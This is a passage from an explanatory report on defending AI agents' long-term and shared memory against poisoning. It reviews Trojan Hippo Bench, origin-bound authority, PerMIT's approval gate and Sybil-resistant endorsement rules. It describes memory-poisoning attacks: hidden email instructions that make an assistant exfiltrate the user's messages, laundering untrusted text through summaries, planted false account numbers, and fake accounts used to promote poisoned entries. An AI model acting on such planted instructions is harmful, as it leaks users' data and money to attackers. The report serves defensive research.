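The protection takes ten model calls per question instead of one, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. Accuracy could fall further when only one entry has the answer, because sampling is as likely to leave out a single correct entry as a single malicious one. Among 20 matches, the correct entry would also appear in most of the samples only 10.4% of the time.

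### When the unusual entry is correct

Any method that favours agreement between entries will sometimes reject the only correct one. Suppose four saved queries count every bike that was out of service, and only Mira's leaves out short repairs. A consensus check that dropped her query would help Jonas, but it would also drop the query when Mira asked her question again, and she would give the insurer the wrong figure.

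A low average rate of false alarms can hide this problem. In the base-rate example, the filter wrongly flags 200 of 9,990 good entries. If 300 of the good entries are unusual, the 200 flagged could include 120 of them. The overall false-alarm rate would still be 2%, but the store would lose 40% of its unusual correct entries. These are often the most useful entries, because a model or a colleague is least likely to know their contents already.

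Sharma tested a simplified version of A-MemGuard, which compares the model's answer using the store with its answer from training alone, and returns the answer from training if they differ. This reduced attack success to 3.8%, compared with 8.0% for SMSR. But the tests used the policies of an invented company, which no model could have learned in training, so the check would probably reject the correct policy as readily as the false one.

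New information raises the same difficulty, because a correct update contradicts older entries. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, address this for systems that search the web repeatedly. Their method keeps the previous answer and updates the probability that it is still right:

S = πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L))

Here π is the earlier support for the old answer and L is its average support from the newly retrieved documents. Suppose the manufacturer shortens the interval for brake checks from three months to two, and π is 0.8. If one of five documents mentions the change and the other four support the old interval, L is 0.8 and S is 0.94, so the old answer stays. S falls to 0.5 only when four of the five support the new interval. The full method also weighs contradictions between documents, but it has the same trade-off. If it accepts a real change sooner, an attacker needs fewer planted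 documents to imitate one.

A system can also keep a doubtful entry without relying on it. *Before It Persists* describes a memory for agents that handle both images and text. The memory stores new observations as evidence and promotes them to beliefs only when they have enough independent support and don't conflict with other entries. *MemGuard* (2026) attaches lasting confidence labels to an agent's memories, and the agent then gives doubtful memories less weight or retires them. It is unrelated to A-MemGuard and deals with ordinary errors rather than attacks. MemGuard scored higher than the best earlier method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and most of the gain came from keeping the labels, not from filtering entries once.

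Holding entries back until they gain independent support loses less information than deleting them, but the delay can matter. If only one mechanic has heard that a brake part is being recalled, colleagues may never independently support the entry, and someone will have to check with the manufacturer.

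## Can a system stay safe with harmful entries in its store?

None of these filters catches every harmful entry. A system can instead assume that some entries are bad and limit the harm they can do. Suppose the bicycle-hire firm's store contains a false bank account number for the tyre supplier. If a filter doesn't recognise the number as false, it fails, but the limits still work as long as no money goes to that account, even if nobody ever notices the entry.

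### Integrity labels

This idea is much older than language models. In 1977 Kenneth Biba proposed giving all data and programs an integrity level, which represents how much trust they deserve. Information may flow only to the same level or a lower one:

x may influence y only if I(x) ≥ I(y)

Under a strict integrity rule, a web page must not influence a payment, because the page has a low integrity level and a payment needs a high one. An assistant that can make payments therefore couldn't read a store containing any low-trust entries. A milder version of the rule lets a program read low-trust data but lowers the program's integrity level when it does.

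In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested the milder version on a simulated email assistant with long-term memory. In the Trojan Hippo attack, the attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions, which the assistant saves to memory when it reads the inbox. The instructions have no effect until the user mentions a sensitive subject such as tax or health. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker. A program refined each attack email by testing variants against the assistant and keeping those that worked best.

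The researchers' policy marks a session as tainted once the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted entry. A tainted session can't send email, and everything it saves becomes tainted. The table compares this policy with three simpler defences in tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro and a retrieval store. The attack came 100 harmless sessions after the assistant read the hostile email.

| Defence | Attack success | Average task success | Harmonic mean |
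|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | 70% |
| Save nothing after reading email | 5% | 71% | 0% |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | 88% |
| Label entries and block sending | 0% | 71% | 0% |

The averages cover seven kinds of task. The harmonic mean, 7 / (1/x₁ + … + 1/x₇), drops sharply if any of the seven success rates is low. If six are 100% and one is 10%, the ordinary average is 87% but the harmonic mean is 44%. The harmonic mean is zero if the assistant fails every task of one kind.

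Labelling stopped every attack, but it also stopped the assistant from reading an email and then replying to it. Saving only the user's own messages was less disruptive, mainly harming tasks that required recalling the assistant's earlier replies. It blocked most attacks because the attacker was an outsider. It would do little against the MINJA attack in a shared store, where the attacker is a user who types the harmful text.

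Taint labels also spread, because everything saved by a session that retrieves a tainted entry is labeled tainted too. If 5% of a store's entries are tainted and each session retrieves five at random, about 23% of sessions retrieve at least one tainted entry (1 − 0.95⁵). Once 23% of the store is tainted, about 73% of sessions do. Real searches aren't random, but in a store with automatic storage, the assistant could soon be unable to act in most sessions.

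### Tying an entry's power to its origin

A less restrictive rule looks at the particular value that an action uses, instead of at everything the session has read. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes such a rule, called origin-bound authority. When an agent saves an entry, software outside the model records which channel it came through, and that origin determines what the entry may do:

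- Text from the user or an authenticated, approved tool may supply values for consequential actions, such as payments, changes to settings or sending data.
- The agent's own notes may inform answers.
- Web pages, outside documents and other users' messages may not drive a consequential action.

The software ignores any claims in an entry about the entry itself, so writing "confirmed by the bank" in a web page does not change the page's authority.

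An attacker can try to hide where an entry came from, which Louck calls laundering. The simplest way is to let the agent summarise it. If the assistant reads an email with the false account number and writes "Tyre supplier: new account 4471" in its own words, the note looks like the firm's own record. Origin-bound authority therefore gives a derived entry no more power than its least trusted source:

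authority(d) ≤ min(authority(s₁), …, authority(sₙ))

d is the new entry and s₁ to sₙ are its sources. The rule also covers a trusted tool that repeats untrusted text, such as accounting software that returns the contents of an uploaded invoice. If summarising could raise an entry's authority, anyone who got the agent to read their text could gain authority just by waiting for the next summary.

Planting several entries that agree doesn't help the attacker either, because untrusted entries don't count as confirmation. The system can act on an untrusted value only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user authorises that particular action. For the tyre supplier, the sources could be the firm's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank. The user's authorisation covers one tool, one value and one amount, and works only once.

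These rules suit outside material better than colleagues' contributions. Louck classes another user's message as untrusted, so almost all entries from other users would need confirmation before they could trigger an action. He leaves memory shared between agents out of scope.

### What Louck proved and tested

Louck modeled the system in TLA+, a language for specifying how software may behave. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement for two confirming sources. A program checked all 3,270 states the model could reach and found no violation. When authority instead depended on an entry's wording or on a traceable link to its source, the program found a violation in which the agent saved untrusted text, paraphrased it and acted on it.

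The program also checked that no single step could turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of entries and sessions, so the program has checked only part of the general result.

He then used eight models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude Opus 4.1, to compare five rules for allowing actions. Every rule allowed all the legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed.

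| Rule for allowing an action | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 84% | 68% |
| Judge the entry's content | 0% | 68% |
| Follow recorded links to its source | 0% | 47% |
| Control data within a session, but trust memory | 84% | 68% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% |

The zero attack success rates are convincing evidence that the software enforces its rule, but the tests supplied correct origin labels. When Louck let the attacker control two independent trusted sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time until he required three sources. Some of the competing rules may also do better in other forms. For example, a rule that assumes memory is clean is bound to fail once someone has poisoned it.

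Removing the route for confirmed values kept attack success at zero but lowered task success from 96% to 77%. Even with this route, a legitimate value with fewer than two confirming sources needs the user's authorisation.

Origin-bound authority doesn't protect ordinary answers. If the store contains an entry that brake pads need a yearly check, the assistant may still tell Jonas that they do. The rule could stop the agent from scheduling yearly checks by itself, but it couldn't stop Jonas from scheduling them after reading the answer.

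### How PerMIT hides entries from the model

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work between two models. The protected model plans the work and calls tools, but it sees the text of an untrusted entry only if someone approves it. A separate reader model searches the untrusted entries but can't use any tools. If a hostile entry takes over the reader, the reader still can't send an email or make a payment.

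The protected model gets a handle, a label such as h₃ that stands for the text the reader found without revealing it. The handle looks the same if the reader found nothing, so the protected model can't use it to infer anything about the store's contents. The protected model can put h₃ into a tool call without knowing what the text says.

Before the tool runs, a gate opens the handle and displays the exact value, its recorded source, the tool that would receive it and the user's original request. A person or another model then accepts or rejects the value. If they accept it, the system saves a new, trusted copy for use with that tool, while the original entry stays untrusted. The protected model can read the copy and use it with the same tool again without another review.

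The reader searches the store by writing short programs, so the store can hold more text than a model can take in at once. The reader has to copy values word for word and cite the entries they came from. Ordinary software checks whether each cited entry exists, but not whether it is true.

PerMIT also has a shared tier in which users can rely on one another's approvals. The rest of this account concerns its single-user part.

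### A false account number at the gate

Suppose an attacker has emailed the bicycle-hire firm, claiming that the tyre supplier's account number is now 4471. The real number is 8205. The payment would go like this:

1. The assistant reads the inbox, and the system saves the email as an untrusted entry. The protected model receives only a handle.
2. A month later, the firm's owner types, "Pay the tyre supplier 640 pounds for April."
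3. The protected model asks the reader for the supplier's account number. The reader finds 4471, and the protected model receives the handle h₃.
4. The protected model calls the payment tool with the amount 640 and the account h₃. The amount needs no approval because the owner typed it, but the handle opens the gate.
5. The gate displays 4471, with the email as its source and the payment tool as its destination.
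6. The owner compares the number with an old invoice and rejects it, so the tool doesn't run.

The attacker's email never reaches the model that makes payments, so any instructions in it can't change that model's plan. But the gate can't detect that 4471 is wrong. If the owner accepts it, the firm pays the attacker, and the system saves a trusted copy of 4471 that it can use for May's payment without further approval.

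Origin-bound authority would require a new authorisation in May, which gives the owner another chance to notice the mistake but also another request to answer. PerMIT saves the owner that work, but its approvals don't specify a purpose, a date or the other details of a payment. If the owner approved an account number for one supplier, PerMIT would also allow it in a payment meant for another.

The gate might also have helped Jonas. He would have seen Mira's query, including the condition that leaves out short repairs, before his agent could read it. He would still have needed to understand the code and notice that the condition was wrong for him.

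### PerMIT's two guarantees

Action Integrity means that every value reaching a sensitive tool exactly matches either what the user typed or what the user approved for that tool. This holds whatever the attacker writes and however the models behave. It assumes that the system labels sources correctly, that nobody can alter saved entries, that the display is accurate, and that users intend each value they approve to go to the named tool. A careless approval, or a mistaken one by a checking model, breaks the last assumption.

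Reasoning Integrity limits how hidden text can affect the protected model. Imagine two runs with the same starting point, typed requests, timing and random choices, but different untrusted entries:

If D(run 1) = D(run 2), then B(run 1) = B(run 2)

If everything the gate displays and everything the user or checking model decides there stay the same, the protected model's behaviour, including its tool calls, must also stay the same. An attacker can therefore influence the protected model only by changing what the gate displays or a decision made there.

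Reasoning Integrity also requires correct labels, unaltered entries and accurate displays, but it doesn't require good approval decisions. It doesn't cover information that leaks through timing, and neither guarantee holds if an attacker controls the software that runs the gate.

Jiang and colleagues checked the core of both proofs in Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The check covers runs of any length, so it is stronger than a search through a small model. Some features, including parts of the procedure for approving several values together, have only written proofs. Lean also can't verify that the software a company installs matches the design in the proof.

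Jiang and colleagues found an example of this problem in the Trojan Hippo benchmark. Das and colleagues had proved that their labelling policy stops the attack, and measured 0% attack success in their own tests. With the model GLM-5, however, 10% of attacks succeeded under the policy in two of the memory designs. The proof was sound, but the program didn't fully implement the policy, because one of the email search tools marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program but not in the part that blocks sending.

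### One store, different models

Trojan Hippo also shows how much the danger depends on the model that reads the store. Jiang and colleagues tested four models with four memory designs and no defence:

- a list of saved facts that is always in the prompt
- facts that a model extracts from conversations and later searches
- a retrieval store containing pieces of past conversations
- a running history of recent conversations

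| Model | Saved list | Extracted facts | Retrieval store | Running history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

In these tests, the same kind of retrieval store was harmless with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and very dangerous with Kimi K2.5. If a firm used both models on one store, a planted entry that did nothing for months could succeed the first time someone asked Kimi a question that triggered it. Switching to a cheaper model could have the same effect, even if nobody changed the store. The memory design also matters, since Kimi was vulnerable with only two of the four designs.

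A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a model is safe. The benchmark has 20 test cases per configuration, so a model that fails 10% of the time would still have about a 12% chance of passing them all (0.9²⁰). The attack may also suit one model better than another. When Das and colleagues refined attacks against GPT-5-mini and used them unchanged on GPT-5, the success rate fell from 80% to 70% with a retrieval store and from 85% to zero with extracted facts. They expect attacks refined against GPT-5 itself to do better.

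Louck also found large differences between models. When he planted openly hostile entries and used no defence, they led to a harmful action in 10% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In further tests by Jiang and colleagues, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in any of the four designs, while 60% succeeded against Gemma 4-31B with a retrieval store. A firm should therefore test each model with the store it will use, and repeat the tests when either changes.

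### Results with PerMIT

Jiang and colleagues then replaced the benchmark's memory with PerMIT. They placed each attack in the store as untrusted email and ran the assistant. They also had the reader look up an email address and tried to pass the reader's answer to the sending tool, so the test didn't depend on the protected model starting the attack.

The runs used different methods to decide at the gate. One method accepted everything, and another always made the right choice, to represent an ideal user. The others used a model to decide, either the one that ran the assistant or a small version of Qwen 3.5. Each cell in the table gives attack success, then the harmonic mean of task success.

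| Memory and gate | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended retrieval store | 0%, 82% | 10%, 67% | 80%, 54% | 20%, 99% |
| PerMIT, accepts everything | 0%, 96% | 10%, 91% | 10%, 90% | 0%, 86% |
| PerMIT, always right | 0%, 96% | 0%, 91% | 0%, 90% | 0%, 86% |
| PerMIT, same model decides | 0%, 90% | 0%, 87% | 0%, 89% | 0%, 79% |
| PerMIT, Qwen 2B decides | 0%, 80% | 0%, 77% | 0%, 67% | 0%, 73% |
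| PerMIT, Qwen 4B decides | 0%, 77% | 0%, 78% | 0%, 50% | 0%, 80% |

No attack succeeded with any of the automated checkers in place. By comparison, A-MemGuard reduced the attack success rate from 80% to 70% against Kimi K2.5 with a retrieval store.

Automated checking made the assistant less useful. Having the same model decide instead of an ideal user lowered the harmonic mean by one to seven percentage points. The two small checkers usually lowered it more, and the larger one wasn't consistently better. When Qwen 4B checked values for Kimi K2.5, it rejected 32% of the harmless ones, and the harmonic mean fell from 90% to 50%.

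PerMIT was more useful than the undefended retrieval store with three of the four models. Approvals may not be the reason, because PerMIT also searches the store differently and its reader may find information better. With GPT-5.4, PerMIT lowered the harmonic mean from ordinary retrieval's 99% to 86%, even with an ideal user.

Perhaps the most informative result is that only 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded with the gate that accepted everything, so much of the protection must come from the rest of the design. Such a gate would release hostile text to the protected model too, but Jiang and colleagues note that the reader's answer may already be harmless, or a refusal, when it reaches the gate.

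A false account number would probably be harder to stop unless the gate checks the payment carefully. It contains no suspicious instruction for the reader to refuse, and the owner has asked for a payment that needs an account number. If the reader finds only the false number, 4471, and the gate accepts everything, the money will go to that account.

Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet refined attacks against PerMIT's automated checkers. The zeros are encouraging, but an attacker who could test many versions of an entry might find one that a checker accepts.

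### Trusted doesn't mean true

Louck's system and PerMIT both base trust on where a value came from or who approved it. If the owner types 8250 instead of 8205, the system treats the wrong number as trusted. It would treat the mechanic's guess about brake pads the same way.

PerMIT's safety therefore depends heavily on how carefully people make decisions at the gate. In harmless tests with three of the models, the gate required 0.82 to 1.04 decisions per task, so someone who gave the assistant 20 such tasks a day would face about 16 to 21 decisions. Many of those tasks were designed to use memory, so ordinary work might require fewer, and reusing approved values would reduce the number further.

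If one in 1,000 of those values were harmful, that person would see one about every ten working weeks. After approving nearly a thousand good values, they might accept the bad one without reading it. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this approval fatigue. Their ideal user never made a mistake, and they didn't measure how long real people take to decide or how often they approve something false.

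## Can contributors vouch for entries without fake accounts taking over?

Approval fatigue would ease if people could rely on one another's checks. If one employee has already compared the tyre supplier's account number with an old invoice, her colleagues shouldn't all have to do it again. A shared store needs a way to promote entries from strangers, so that other people's agents can use them without a new approval each time.

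The simplest rule is to promote an entry once enough contributors approve it. But this rule counts accounts, and one person may have many. Gaining influence by posing as many participants is called a Sybil attack. If 20 honest mechanics vote against a false entry, an attacker with 21 accounts can outvote them. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) describes such an attack as trivial for an attacker who can create accounts freely.

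In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) studied computer networks that protect themselves through redundancy, such as giving the same job to several machines. This fails if one attacker owns all the machines. One remedy is for a trusted agency to certify identities. Douceur showed that without a central authority, it is always possible for one attacker to pose as many participants, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination.

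A company is therefore in a better position than a public website where anyone can register with an email address, because its login system can limit each employee to one account. An attacker can still take over real accounts or recruit employees, but can't create large numbers of fake accounts.

### How PerMIT promotes an entry

In PerMIT's shared tier, each approval a user gives at the gate also counts as an endorsement of that exact text for that tool.

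Suppose several hundred bicycle-hire firms share a store of workshop advice, and a mechanic called Ada has a note on how often to replace a certain brake pad. The note would go through these steps:

1. Ada approves the note for her own use and decides to publish it. A model may suggest publishing it but can't do so itself.
2. A mechanic at another firm needs the same information. The gate shows him the exact text, and he accepts it for his maintenance planner. The system logs his endorsement of that text for that tool.
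3. The system promotes the note for the planner if N different people endorse it and nobody rejects it before a fixed waiting period ends. Other users' agents can then use it without asking.
4. If somebody rejects the note during this period, promotion freezes for every tool. The note stays in the store with a warning, and people can still approve it for their own use.
5. The next k eligible people who make a decision about the note form a panel. If m of them accept it, the system restores it, and it continues to collect endorsements. If k + 1 − m reject it, the system evicts it, along with shared entries derived from it.

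Each account can endorse a given text only once, and panel members must not have judged that text before. Endorsements apply only to the exact wording, so an edited version starts with none. This stops an attacker from collecting endorsements for a harmless note and keeping them after changing it.

A rejection freezes an entry instead of deleting it, because honest reviewers sometimes reject good entries. If each reviewer accepts a good entry 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that ten reviewers all accept it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Deleting entries at the first rejection would therefore remove most of the good ones, and it would let an attacker delete any entry with a single account.

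The panel makes wrongful removal much rarer. With k = 31 panel members and m = 20 acceptances needed to keep an entry, eviction takes 12 rejections. If three members are fake accounts that always reject, and the other 28 accept good entries 90% of the time, the panel evicts a good entry about 0.1% of the time. PerMIT also suspends an account's right to start disputes if panels keep overruling its rejections.

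### The chance of promoting a poisoned entry

Jiang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that a poisoned entry is promoted in one attempt:

P(promotion) ≤ (1 − q_pre)^(N − f) + Σ C(k − f_s, h) × (1 − q_pan)^h × q_pan^(k − f_s − h)

The sum runs from h = m − f_s to h = k − f_s. The symbols stand for the following:

- N is the quorum, the number of endorsements needed for promotion.
- f is the number of accounts the attacker ever controls, and f_s is how many of those can ever sit on a panel.
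- q_pre is the lowest chance that an honest person catches the poison at the ordinary gate, and q_pan is the same for an honest panel member.
- k is the size of the panel, and m is the number of acceptances needed to restore an entry.
- h is the number of honest panel members who wrongly accept the entry.
- C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h people from n.

The formula adds the chances that a poisoned entry is promoted by each of two routes. On the ordinary route, nobody rejects the entry. The attacker's accounts supply f endorsements, so the other N − f must come from honest people who miss the poison. On the panel route, somebody rejects the entry but the panel restores it. The attacker's panel members supply f_s acceptances, so at least m − f_s of the honest members must miss the poison.

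Let N = 10, k = 31 and m = 20, and let every honest reviewer catch poison 80% of the time. If the attacker has three fake accounts, all eligible for the panel, seven honest people must miss the poison on the ordinary route:

0.2⁷ = 0.0000128

On the panel route, at least 17 of the 28 honest members must miss it, which has a probability of about 0.0000028. The total is about 0.0000156, or 1.6 in 100,000. The protection weakens quickly as the attacker gains accounts:

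| Fake accounts | Ordinary route | Panel route | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0013% | 0.0003% | 0.0016% |
| 6 | 0.16% | 0.008% | 0.17% |
| 9 | 20% | 0.16% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.4% | No protection |

Each extra fake account makes the ordinary route five times as likely, because one fewer honest person has to miss the poison. Ten fake accounts can fill the quorum by themselves. PerMIT also requires endorsers to come from different groups, such as different organisations, which could make ten usable accounts harder to get. The formula leaves out this requirement.

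In the earlier example of 200 contributors, each with a 0.5% chance of being compromised, an attacker would control one account on average. If the risks were independent, the chance of ten or more would be only about one in ten million. But a fraudulent email that deceived a whole department could compromise ten accounts at once. An attacker could also collect accounts over several years, so f counts every account they ever control. If an attacker can create unlimited identities, no finite f exists, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then has no basis.

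The result also depends heavily on how often reviewers catch poison. With three fake accounts, lowering the catch rate from 80% to 60% raises the limit about 1,500-fold, to 2.3%. The rate has to hold for the least careful reviewers an attacker can reach, because the attacker may be able to influence who sees the entry. If the seven honest endorsers each caught poison only 30% of the time, the probability of it getting through by the ordinary route alone would be 0.7⁷, or about 8%.

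An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts could be as high as 1.6%. PerMIT limits how often each account can submit entries, but every rewording counts as a new entry that the same people can endorse again. Someone who believed one version will probably be easier to fool with the next, so the catch rate may fall with repeated attempts.

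### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that each reviewer catches the poison at the stated rate even when all the earlier reviewers have missed it. Reviewers' errors don't have to be independent, but this assumption is unlikely to hold if reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of poison.

Suppose every reviewer relies on the same model, which recognises 80% of poisoned entries and always misses the other 20%. If one reviewer misses an entry, they all do, so adding reviewers would not help. The chance that seven reviewers all miss a poisoned entry would be 20%, compared with 0.00128% if their errors were independent.

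Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that correlated errors caused more poisoned entries to be promoted and more good ones to be evicted. They recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users. This should help, but different reviewers can still share a source of error. For example, agents that consult the same poisoned store may make the same mistake. Shen and colleagues found that a second such agent usually repeated the first one's unsafe choice.

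A panel can also judge an entry for the wrong use, because its members may want the same text for different tools. People compiling a contact list might accept a false account number that would be dangerous in a payment. The entry would still need ten endorsements for the payment tool, but the panel would have lifted the freeze that kept it from collecting them.

Mira's query is a harder case, because it is right for some people. PerMIT assumes that a promoted entry doesn't depend on context and leaves the publisher and reviewers to judge whether this is true. If ten colleagues who also report to insurers endorsed her query for the database tool, the system would promote it. Jonas's agent could then use it without showing him the condition about short repairs, a check that might have helped him.

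### Five billion simulated attempts

Jiang and colleagues tested the promotion rules in five billion simulated attempts. Their main setting had a quorum of ten, a panel of 31, and two fake accounts, one of them eligible for the panel. If reviewers catch poison 60% of the time, the formula gives a limit of 0.9%.

They also tried nine attack strategies against reviewers with catch rates of 50%, 60% and 70%, and none exceeded the limit. An attacker who watched the results and stopped at the right time did much better than one who showed the entry to everyone. In one comparison, the attacker who stopped early succeeded about 43 times as often and exposed the entry to about a seventh as many inspections.

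These simulations are good evidence that the formula describes the promotion rules correctly. They don't show how well people or models recognise poison, because the researchers chose the catch rates. Measuring those rates in a real store would require planting entries known to be false, since a log of approvals doesn't show which approvals were mistakes.

At a 60% catch rate, almost all of the 0.9% risk comes from the panel route, which doesn't depend on the quorum. Requiring more endorsements would therefore barely lower the risk, while better reviewers would lower both parts of it.

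Another simulation, with 120 users and 122 entries, two of them poisoned, measured how much work users save by sharing. Reusing promoted entries saved each user an average of 2.36 required approvals, a 38% drop from about 6.2 to 3.9. These figures leave out the time people spend reading entries and the entries they reject. Raising the quorum from 3 to 14 added only 0.64 approvals per user and made the limit on promoting poison 58 times lower, so a very small quorum seems a poor way to save effort.

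### Communities of up to 90 agents

Jiang and colleagues then had real models build shared stores without human help. They used the telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. These tasks include fixing problems with picture messages and mobile data. For each of three models, they ran communities of 12, 24, 60 and 90 agents. The agents solved tasks, published what they had learned and reviewed one another's entries.

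The researchers also submitted 12 entries containing direct attack instructions, and the agents promoted none of them. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if each entry had a 20% chance of promotion, none of the 12 would be promoted about 7% of the time. The test also didn't measure whether individual agents accepted an entry for their own use before the community had decided on it.

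The researchers tested whether the stores were useful by giving them to new agents, which attempted 24 held-back tasks twice each. The table shows average task scores out of 100. The last column shows the average gain from PerMIT across all four community sizes, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Model | No shared store | PerMIT, 90 agents | Unfiltered sharing, 90 agents | Average gain from PerMIT |
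|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9 | 79.9 | 88.2 | 13.6 (6.5 to 20.9) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.2 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 11.2 (3.4 to 19.8) |
| GLM-5 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 100 | 0.5 (−5.2 to 7.8) |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 clearly improved. GLM-5 did not, probably because it already scored 95.8 without help. In a similar test on banking tasks, none of the three models showed a clear gain. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the banking agents could already look up what they needed in the documents, while the telecom agents had to learn from experience.

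Unfiltered sharing scored higher than PerMIT with all three models, though the researchers didn't test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. The promotion rules may have kept out useful knowledge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, the filtered store had 48 entries and the unfiltered one had 71. Nobody was attacking the stores in this comparison. A firm would have to weigh the possible loss of useful knowledge against the harm a poisoned entry could do.

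Larger communities built larger stores without much more work per agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, increasing the number of agents from 24 to 90 raised the number of entries from 7 to 48, while reviews per agent rose only from 13.9 to 14.3. With the other two models, reviews per agent fell.

The communities of 12 were too small to supply the 20 panel acceptances needed to restore an entry or the 12 further rejections needed to evict it, so any entry that an agent rejected stayed frozen. A bicycle-hire firm with a dozen employees would have the same problem. It could use a smaller panel, but this would give much less protection. If a panel of five needed three acceptances and one member was a fake account, it would restore a poisoned entry about 18% of the time, even if each honest reviewer caught poison 80% of the time.

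Each community also used one model for all its work, so its reviewers probably shared many blind spots. The researchers ran each combination of model and size only once and didn't refine the 12 attack entries by testing versions against the reviewers.

The study is a preprint. Jiang and colleagues used Lean to check their proofs for the single-user part of PerMIT, but they give only written proofs for the shared tier.

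### What Wikipedia's record adds

Wikipedia has let strangers edit its articles since 2001, so it has a much longer record of open review than any shared store for AI agents. Most edits appear immediately and other people review them afterwards, which is the opposite of PerMIT's order.

Wikipedia's volunteers and automated programs often reverse obvious vandalism within minutes, but a plausible falsehood can last much longer. In 2005 the journalist John Seigenthaler discovered that his Wikipedia biography had falsely linked him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy for about four months.

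In 2016, Kumar, West and Leskovec found a similar pattern in Wikipedia's hoax articles. Editors caught most hoaxes quickly, but a few survived for a long time and other websites cited them. People were not good at telling hoaxes from genuine articles when the researchers tested them. This is a reason to doubt that reviewers would catch 80% of carefully written poison, although judging an article on an unfamiliar subject may be harder than judging a note about one's own work.

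In 2015, Wikipedia's volunteers blocked 381 fake accounts after uncovering a network that wrote promotional articles for money. Wikipedia's editors usually settle disputes by discussion instead of counting votes, which makes extra accounts less powerful, but a group of fake accounts can still make it look as if many editors agree.

PerMIT has stricter checks than Wikipedia for entries that few people use. Until an entry has ten endorsements, each user must approve it before using it. But Wikipedia readers can always see an article, check its sources and correct it. After an entry is promoted in PerMIT, most users no longer see it at the gate, so they are less likely to notice that it is wrong, although PerMIT can still suspend it if someone rejects it.
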